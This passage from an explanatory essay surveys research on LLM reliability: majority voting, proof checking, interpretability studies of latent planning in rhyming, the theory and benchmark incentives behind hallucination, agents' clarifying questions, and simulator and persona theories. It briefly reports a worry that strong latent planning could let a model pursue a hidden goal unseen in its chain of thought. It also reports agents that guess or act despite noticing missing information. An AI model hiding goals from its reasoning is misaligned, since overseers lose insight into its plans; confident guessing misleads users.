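For p = 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect solution is about 99.9%. Both figures assume that errors are independent. When the model was tested twice on 10,000 positions, it repeated no mistake from one run in the other, but on the full puzzle one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The task is much easier than it sounds, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues say their method handles "execution" and leave "insight", meaning coming up with a strategy, to future work. Voting also reduces accuracy if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Even so, the result shows that a model that is unreliable in one long attempt can be used to build a reliable system.

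### When a program does the checking

When a program can check the answer, an agent needs only one correct attempt. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this reasoning to formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that a piece of software has a certain property. A small program called a proof checker checks each line of the proof. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a model "hallucinates" a proof, because the checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again.

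Sikka and Sikka single out software as an area where agents' checks will fail, because the number of states a program can be in grows exponentially with its size. But a proof can cover all those states without listing them, just as a proof in algebra can cover every number. The program that checks the proof is ordinary software, so the limits of a language model don't apply to it. It can't make the model find a proof, but it rejects invalid ones, so a mistake that might have gone unnoticed shows up as a failed check. A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, however, so a program can pass the check and still not do what its users need.

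### Limits that remain

Some problems are too hard for any computer, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats these undecidable problems as a source of hallucinations, and gives a proof that every language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. But the proof assumes only that a model is a computable function, so it applies to any other software too. It also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on the inputs people actually use.

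The limit on a single pass is specific to transformers. Because of it, an agent that has to answer or choose its next action immediately may fail at a task that it could do with a few hundred tokens of reasoning or a short script. Developers can often fix this by letting the agent reason longer or run more code.

Most tasks companies give agents are far below these limits. Looking up an airline's rule and changing a booking takes very little computation, so when an agent cancels the wrong flight, the cause must be something else.

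## Do models plan ahead of the next token?

A language model writes one token at a time, and critics often conclude that it considers only one token at a time and so cannot plan. If they are right, an agent built on a language model would choose each action without considering its consequences. It might, for instance, cancel a customer's flight before checking whether the replacement has any seats.

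Language models are next-token predictors in the sense that they output one token at a time, but this doesn't show that they don't plan ahead. People also speak one word at a time, and *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites several psychological studies in which speakers plan words before they say them. Language models might still not plan ahead if training rewards nothing beyond the next token. We therefore have to ask what training rewards and what researchers find inside the trained models.

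### Why training could reward looking ahead

One of the researchers behind *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude, argues that next-token training itself encourages a little planning. The researcher gives the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", a model has to account for the vowel at the start of the following word.

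The training loss measures how much looking ahead helps. Suppose a model that hasn't yet computed the answer, "astronomer", gives "An" a probability of 20% because "A" is more common. Its loss on that token is 1.61. A model that has already computed the answer might give "An" 98%, for a loss of 0.02. The second model predicts the next token better because it has already computed the word that comes after it.

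### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task where this doesn't work. It is like finding a route on a railway map with one central station and several lines that run out from it and never meet again. Each station has a random number. The model gets a shuffled list of pairs of neighbouring stations, along with the numbers of the central station and the destination, and must write out the route between them. On a small map, the two lines from station 7 might be 7–23–4–61 and 7–88–15–30. If the destination is 30, the answer is 7, 88, 15, 30.

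The only hard choice is the first one, because both 23 and 88 are next to 7. The model can settle it by working backwards from 30 to 15 to 88.

During training, however, the model is given all the correct earlier stations when it predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. To predict 15 after 88, it only has to find the pair in the list that starts with 88. This look-up works for every station except the first one out of the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

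Once the model has learned the look-up, only one token in each puzzle still provides a training signal for working backwards, and that signal is weak. Suppose the route takes five backward steps, and the model could use any of ten operations at each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations works. A combination with four correct steps does no better than one with none, so training can't improve the model gradually.

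Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these puzzles, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The networks learned the training puzzles perfectly. On new maps with five lines, they found the right route about 20% of the time, the same as picking a line at random. When the researchers supplied a wrong first station, the networks nearly always followed that line to its end.

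The same kinds of network learned the task well when they had to write the route backwards, from the destination to the centre. They could do the computation, so the fault lay in how the training presented it. Hiding the earlier stations during training also helped on some of the easier maps, but on most maps, models trained this way couldn't learn even the training puzzles. In the original task, the model goes wrong at its first choice, so the failure isn't the build-up of small errors that LeCun describes.

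Later work also traces the failure to the next-token objective. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the failure persists even with plenty of data, but a transformer can learn the task when trained to predict several tokens at once. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether a standard language model trained with teacher forcing can learn the task.

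The puzzle therefore shows a real weakness of the training objective, but its designers built it to expose that weakness. In these puzzles, working backwards helps predict only one token. Ordinary text makes planning easier to learn. A model can learn that people who study the stars are astronomers from thousands of sentences in which "astronomer" is the next word, and then use that knowledge one word earlier, to choose "An".

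Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories are more like the puzzle. A novelist may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory will later resolve, while a model in training can predict the resolution from the pages before it. They conjecture that such a model would invent conflicts arbitrarily and then force a resolution, though they haven't tested this. A simple remedy for the railway map is to let the model write the route backwards in its chain of thought before it answers.

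### How to look for a plan that nobody wrote down

For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. If the model has a plan it hasn't written out, the plan must be encoded in these numbers.

One way to look for planning is probing. Researchers record a model's activations at a chosen point in many texts, such as the end of a line, and note which word the model writes several tokens later. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that word from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about the later word.

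But the model may not use that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although counting in twos takes no planning. The same problem arises with poems. At the end of a line about a sudden fright, the activations will contain information about the word "fright", and a probe can learn that "night" often follows in the next line. The model might never use those activations when it produces the rhyme.

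Activation patching tests whether a model's activations at one position influence a later rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran models on pairs of poems that were identical except that the first line ended in, say, "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They copied the activations at a single position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then let the model continue. If the next line rhymes with "fear", the copied activations must have influenced the rhyme. A related method, steering, takes the average difference between two groups of activations, such as those for lines ending in "-ick" and lines ending in "-ain", and adds it to the model's activations.

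Patching shows where information is but reveals little about how the model uses it. To study how it is used, researchers build feature circuits. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce part of the model's computation using a large set of features. Most features are off at any moment, and each ideally responds to one idea, such as accountants. The researchers calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others, and trace these effects from the output back to the input. Then they switch features off or turn them up to test whether the output changes as they expected from the circuit.

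Hanna and Ameisen say a model is doing latent planning only if one of its internal representations has two effects. It must cause the model to write a particular later word (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". That isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" next even without representing Austin.

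### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used feature circuits to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

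When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line has a different ending and different words leading up to it, so the features pass both of Hanna and Ameisen's tests. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word, such as "green", made the line end in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, they tried the same kind of change at other positions, but it worked only at the line break.

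One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a model writing one token at a time can't look beyond the next one, but it doesn't show how often models look ahead. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Its transcoder may have missed some of these features, or Claude may not always plan. Other researchers couldn't check the result because Anthropic doesn't release the model.

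Anthropic has since tried the same couplet on a newer and larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. They edited the description of the activation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered Opus with the difference.

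"Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time. Some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The choice of poem also weakens the result, because Opus may have remembered the rhyme instead of planning it. Without the edit, its second line was word for word the one that Haiku had written, which Anthropic had already published.

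### Most open models look back at the rhyme

The evidence from open models, whose parameters anyone can download, is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a task much like the astronomer example. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an", getting more than 80% of these cases right.

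In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models that had succeeded less likely to write "an". Turning them up to five times their usual strength helped models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference when the correct word was "a". Hanna and Ameisen think planning matters more when the correct word isn't the one a model would usually write. The smaller models' mistakes resemble GPT-4's on the ciphers, where it wrote "own" for "owl", because in both cases the model wrote the more common word.

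The smaller models could work out what came later but failed to choose earlier words that fit it. On a similar task, they could calculate how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

The Qwen-3 models planned little when writing rhyming couplets, where planning would have to reach further ahead. The largest model found a rhyme about 60% of the time, mostly by a simpler method. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the end of a line of poetry caused the network to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. This counts as forward planning, with little sign of backward planning.

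Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes slightly later in the text. Yet patching the line break had a clear effect in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where 63% of lines switched to the new rhyme. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost no lines switched. These two models had the rhyme information at the line break but didn't rely on it, so probes alone would have suggested that they planned the rhyme there.

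In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, small parts of the network that move information between tokens. These heads carry the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. Patching random heads had no effect.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Much of their apparent disagreement with Ma and Rui is about what counts as a plan. Their steering worked in every model when they applied it to the last word of the first line. When they applied it at the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's results. Steering the last word is weaker evidence of planning, because turning a model's representation of "fright" into one of "fear" is much like changing the word in the poem, and a model that picks its rhyme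 at the last moment would respond to that too.

Maar and colleagues found better evidence in the words before the rhyme. Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards rhymes in "-ain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In another test, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, which means the earlier words in the second line already made that rhyme more likely. When the team steered answers to questions towards a different noun, the article before the noun also changed from "an" to "a".

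Both sets of results make sense if most of these models look only a few words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found some features in the largest Qwen-3 model that prepare for short phrases such as "in the night", but not for whole lines. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that matter most for the rhyme usually affect the output near the end of the line. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the planning horizon depends on the task and that predictions draw mostly on recent computation. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

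In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a plan at the line break in four small open models and didn't find one. When he forced a word into the line break, the models nearly always wrote it as the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. He treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies rather than a refutation of it, partly because his transcoders were far smaller than Anthropic's.

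The success rates below come from different methods, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Lines that took the new ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Added a feature for a new last word | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Edited a description of the line break | About 50%, in one poem |
| Gemma-3-27B | Copied the line break from a poem with another rhyme | 63% |
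| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Copied the line break from a poem with another rhyme | Close to none |
| Small open models, up to 2.6 billion parameters | Copied the line break at every layer at once | 11 of 1,260, against 4 with no change |

Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, because Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Training may be part of the explanation. Hanna and Ameisen point out that teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning it continues from whatever it wrote, which could encourage more planning. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions. But neither team compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so the idea remains a guess.

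### From rhymes to agents

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. A coding agent may have to keep to a goal through hundreds of tool calls, and we can infer little about whether it can do that from seeing a model plan a rhyme.

Agents mostly handle longer plans by writing the steps in a chain of thought or a file and rereading them later. When the surrounding program replaces a long transcript with a written summary, anything the model represented internally but never wrote down is lost. People can also read written plans, which helps with safety. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with strong latent planning could work towards a hidden goal without revealing it in its chain of thought, but they saw little complex planning in Qwen-3.

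*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) probed Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning while they reasoned in writing. One task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe predicted the answer no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy jumped above 90%. On easier questions, there were early hints of the answer.

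Xu and colleagues' counting task supports the claim that the model hasn't computed the answer before it does the counting. This is narrower than their conclusion that models have a "myopic horizon", because a model could lack the answer and still have a plan. A person counting the same digits would know how to do it from the start without knowing the answer.

Moves in a maze are closer to what we mean by a plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether a decoder could read GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves across a grid from its activations. Just after the model had reasoned about the maze, the decoder got the next move right 66% of the time. It got all five of the first moves correct in only about 7% of cases at best, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Later moves were easier to read before the model reasoned than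 after. The activations therefore contain a rough plan that extends beyond the next move, but they contain little about later moves, or at least little that this decoder could read.

The same agent could handle a goal that required intermediate steps. It always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But in mazes with no door, it still picked up the key 17% of the time. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

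We can't tell from an agent's behavior alone whether it has a plan. For example, agents vary the order of their actions between runs, which could mean that they have no plan or that they follow a different good plan each time.

No published study seems to have measured whether agents that look further ahead internally complete more tasks, or longer ones. The closest is *Represented but Not Used*, in which Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined three open models. The agents had to cross small mazes, seeing only the neighbouring squares, or buy products in WebShop, the simulated shop. In the mazes, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 13% of the time and went back and forth between the same moves in 81% of its runs.

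Luo and colleagues trained a probe to predict from an agent's activations which available action would lead to the best result. In the mazes, the agents chose a worse move on 34% to 58% of decisions even though the probe identified the best one. On less than 2%, the agents chose the best move and the probe didn't identify it. In WebShop, the agents chose the worse product while the probe identified the better one about 40% of the time. Such an agent may fail because it doesn't act on what it has worked out, rather than because it doesn't look ahead.

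Since a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, the team also tested whether changing the activations would change the agents' choices. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe uses had little consistent effect. It worked better to measure how the activations change when, say, a square goes from free to blocked, and to use those changes to push the agent towards the action that the probe's output favoured. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on 100 test mazes rose from 14% to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 58% to 64%, which could be chance. In WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B's average score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 out of 1.

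These gains show that the activations can affect an agent's performance, but they don't prove that the agents had already identified better actions. The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, using the shortest routes in the mazes and the results of 40 trial continuations for each product in the shop. In the mazes, the program also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe rated highest. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the researchers' information rather than from a plan the agent had made but not followed.

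## Do models guess when they do not know?

An agent that plans ahead may still lack a fact it needs, and must then guess, ask or decline. A model trained on existing text seems likely to guess. The words "her birthday is" usually come before a date, because people who don't know a birthday rarely write about it.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations, and they prove that a model that fits its training text well must produce some. In their argument, "next-token predictor" refers to the model's training objective.

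### Why true training text leads to false statements

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text, which we assume is all true, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. If there are |E| possible false statements, we count the model as answering "true" when it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "false" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

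error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a false statement. |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them.

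A model can fail the quiz in two ways, and both lead it to write false statements. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects many true statements, much of the training text's probability lies on statements below that threshold. When δ is zero, the model must put the same total probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up only half the quiz.

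If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It therefore gets every true statement wrong, and true statements make up half the quiz. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model picking dates at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would fit the training text badly and δ would be large. Next-token training pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too little probability to all the statements above the threshold, raising their probabilities by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy loss.

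The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. The errors come from fitting the distribution of text, so a system that produced whole paragraphs at once would make them too.

### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the first version of this result, and the 2025 paper extends it to questions and to answers of "I don't know". For birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

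error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that are the only example to give a particular person's birthday. If there are 100 million examples and 20 million are of this kind, s is 20%, the next two terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, and a calibrated model must get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

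The number of one-off birthdays indicates how many birthdays are missing altogether, even though the model could memorise the one-off birthdays themselves. A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species, should expect roughly a 20% chance that the next bird is a new species. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Likewise, about a fifth of the questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and the model can only guess those.

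### What the theorem assumes

The birthday bound assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, which is not true of much of what an agent needs to know. Reasoning can't reveal a stranger's birthday, but it can help a model count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and gets the count right.

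The 2023 version goes further and treats every statement missing from the training text as equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that this would make it practically impossible for any model to discover anything. The paper instead assumes that some unseen statements are promising candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. A model writing such candidates makes between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries for each falsehood. If the probabilities range from 20% to 50%, the model makes between one discovery for every four falsehoods and one for every falsehood.

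They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, varying the share of facts that appeared once. A higher share consistently led to more correct predictions of results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. So this share, which predicts hallucinations about birthdays, can also predict discoveries in a field where the facts have some structure.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 framework doesn't really define truth. It treats as a "fact" anything the source of the training text might produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that could never appear there. They also show that making a model less calibrated doesn't by itself prevent hallucination. Under the framework's other assumptions, any model that assigns much probability to statements outside its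 training data will very probably produce false ones, and more data alone won't change that.

The theorem has little bearing on the assistants people use. In the birthday example, later training that raised δ to 20% would reduce the guaranteed error rate to zero. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

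### Why guessing pays

The second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that post-training hasn't removed guessing because most tests reward it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so it should guess. If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model should decline.

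Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises a model's expected score only if its confidence in the answer is above t.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing when 30% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most current tests) | 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.07 | Guess |
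| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | Decline |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | Decline |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a coding agent must fix a bug and a program runs tests on the fix. An agent that correctly reports that the bug description is too vague gets the same zero as one that submits broken code. Giving the agent a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess is still more likely to score than "I don't know".

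If this is right, the errors start with next-token training and persist because of what developers reward afterwards. The arithmetic is correct, but the paper includes no experiment showing that changing the scoring makes a model guess less.

*Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post about the paper's introduction, asks why, if developers train for benchmark scores, leading models now hallucinate less while their scores keep rising. It offers another explanation for guessing. The people and reward models that score answers during post-training lack some of the facts, so they may score a convincing invention above an honest "I don't know". On this view, guessing still comes from rewards given after pretraining, but developers would need better-informed graders to reduce it, and changing the benchmarks wouldn't be enough.

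### Calibration before and after post-training

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. OpenAI's 2023 charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, compare GPT-4's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but the version after reinforcement learning was noticeably less so.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps identify which part of post-training worsens calibration. It compares three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base version and an instruction-tuned version, trained with the same kind of loss as next-token prediction, were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on people's preferences between answers, was much worse calibrated. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated too, though base models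 became underconfident when they reasoned in writing before answering.

The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's.

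Next-token training makes models better calibrated, which critics who call them next-token predictors rarely mention. But a calibrated model can still invent things. If a model is asked for a date it doesn't know and gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365, those probabilities accurately reflect its ignorance, but the program that samples from them will still print a date. A useful model has to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and it learns to do this from next-token training only to the extent that the training text contains such answers.

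### How often models decline

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research for a general audience, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table below apply the scoring rules described above.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
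| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off for a wrong answer | −4 | −51 |

The two models get about the same number of questions right, but o4-mini makes nearly three times as many errors. It would still rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard, which counts only correct answers. Both models began with next-token training, so later training probably explains the difference.

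Reasoning doesn't explain how often models decline to answer, either. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise what it doesn't know. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, hardly ever declines.

Models from 2026 still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to the website Live in the Future. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly, so a model that always declined when it didn't know would score zero. The companies behind all three models have since released newer ones.

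*Paper close reading* repeated the birthday question in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both replied that they didn't know. DeepSeek's current chat model again invented a date three times in a row, but when the prompt explicitly gave it the option of saying it didn't know, it did so. Evidently it could detect that it lacked the answer, but it guessed by default.

### Do agents ask for what is missing?

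Agents often lack information that only the user has, such as which of two bookings to change. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theorem because nobody can tell from the user's request and the agent's reply alone whether the agent guessed right. Their point about incentives still applies, since most tests give no credit for asking for clarification.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks that were missing information, and they had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions and Claude's came 50% of the way through, by which time an agent may already have done something it can't undo.

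Newer agents don't necessarily ask more. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. Most of these omissions were in tasks about finding information, where only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of tasks (23.0% and 11.8%). On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked 78% of the time when the user had requested a review first, mostly just to confirm, and 16% of the time when the user had told them to go ahead.

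An agent that rarely asks questions isn't always at fault, because some gaps in a request don't matter and the agent can fill others with a sensible assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between research agents that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. Users can correct an assumption if the agent states it, but otherwise they may never discover it.

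Asking more questions doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to judge agents' questions and found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones in 38% of the trials where it asked any. Gemini models more often asked too little.

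*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that good answers to clarifying questions would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would do little to stop them breaking constraints. How often agents asked such questions varied substantially with the harness, the program around the model.

An agent that doesn't ask may not have noticed that information is missing, or it may have noticed and acted anyway. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested an extreme case by replacing the whole task description with a meaningless placeholder. The agents worked in simulated households, science labs and shops, and could either act or ask what the task was. Some wrote in their reasoning that the task was missing but still acted instead of asking.

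In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested more directly whether models act on their uncertainty. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for probability estimates and decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then checked whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers.

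For the most capable models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the model's other answers. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the same choice as a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined closely.

These results don't show that the probabilities were accurate, since a model can be consistently overconfident. Each prompt also named what was uncertain and asked for a single decision, whereas an agent on a long task has to notice the uncertainty for itself. Still, the results weaken one explanation for why capable models guess, which is that their stated confidence has nothing to do with their choices.

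Developers can also train agents to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward questions that were relevant to a software task and that the user could answer. The resulting model matched GPT-5's performance on tasks with missing information while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

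## Does an agent act like a character from its training text?

A text is easier to predict if you know who is writing it. On a medical forum, a careful doctor and a confident quack will finish the sentence "For a fever like that you should" differently. A model that can tell from the earlier posts which of them is writing will therefore have a lower training loss. It may then learn to continue the text as whichever writer its input suggests. An agent's reliability would then depend partly on the character it is continuing. If a booking number were missing, an agent continuing as a careful clerk would ask for it, while one continuing as a bluffer would make one up.

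This is a richer reading of "next-token predictor" than those in the earlier sections. It starts from the training objective and adds a claim about how the network works: it represents writers and characters, and these representations shape what it writes.

### Simulators and the characters they produce

In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI mostly discussed three designs. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes them as an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out orders and an oracle that answers questions. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is instead a simulator, and called the characters in the text it produces "simulacra". A character can have goals that the model doesn't have, janus argues, just as a person can have plans even though the laws of physics, which apply equally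 to people and rocks, have none.

The essay's central claim, called the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. The same model can write both sides of an argument, or a villain whose plan fails because villains' plans usually fail in such stories.

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah later applied the idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They claim that during next-token training, a model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves. They say the idea isn't new and credit Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), janus, a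 2023 paper on role play by Shanahan and colleagues, and nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025), among others.

janus was writing about base models, which will continue as almost anyone. The persona selection model is a stronger claim, because it says that a model is still writing a character after all the later training.

### A predictor can be more able than the people it predicts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that imitating people need not stop a model from becoming more capable or more reliable than they are. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short code, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code. Suppose a web page lists codes, each followed by the original text. The person who wrote the page only had to compute each code from its text, but a model that predicted the text perfectly would have to work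 it out from the code. The prime factors in the first section are another example. So is a scientific paper, because the researchers could write down the result of their experiment, while a model has to predict it.

The argument shows that the training objective doesn't limit models to human ability, but not how far beyond it any model will get. Winning lottery numbers are also impossible to predict, and a model trained on them would only learn to give every number the same probability.

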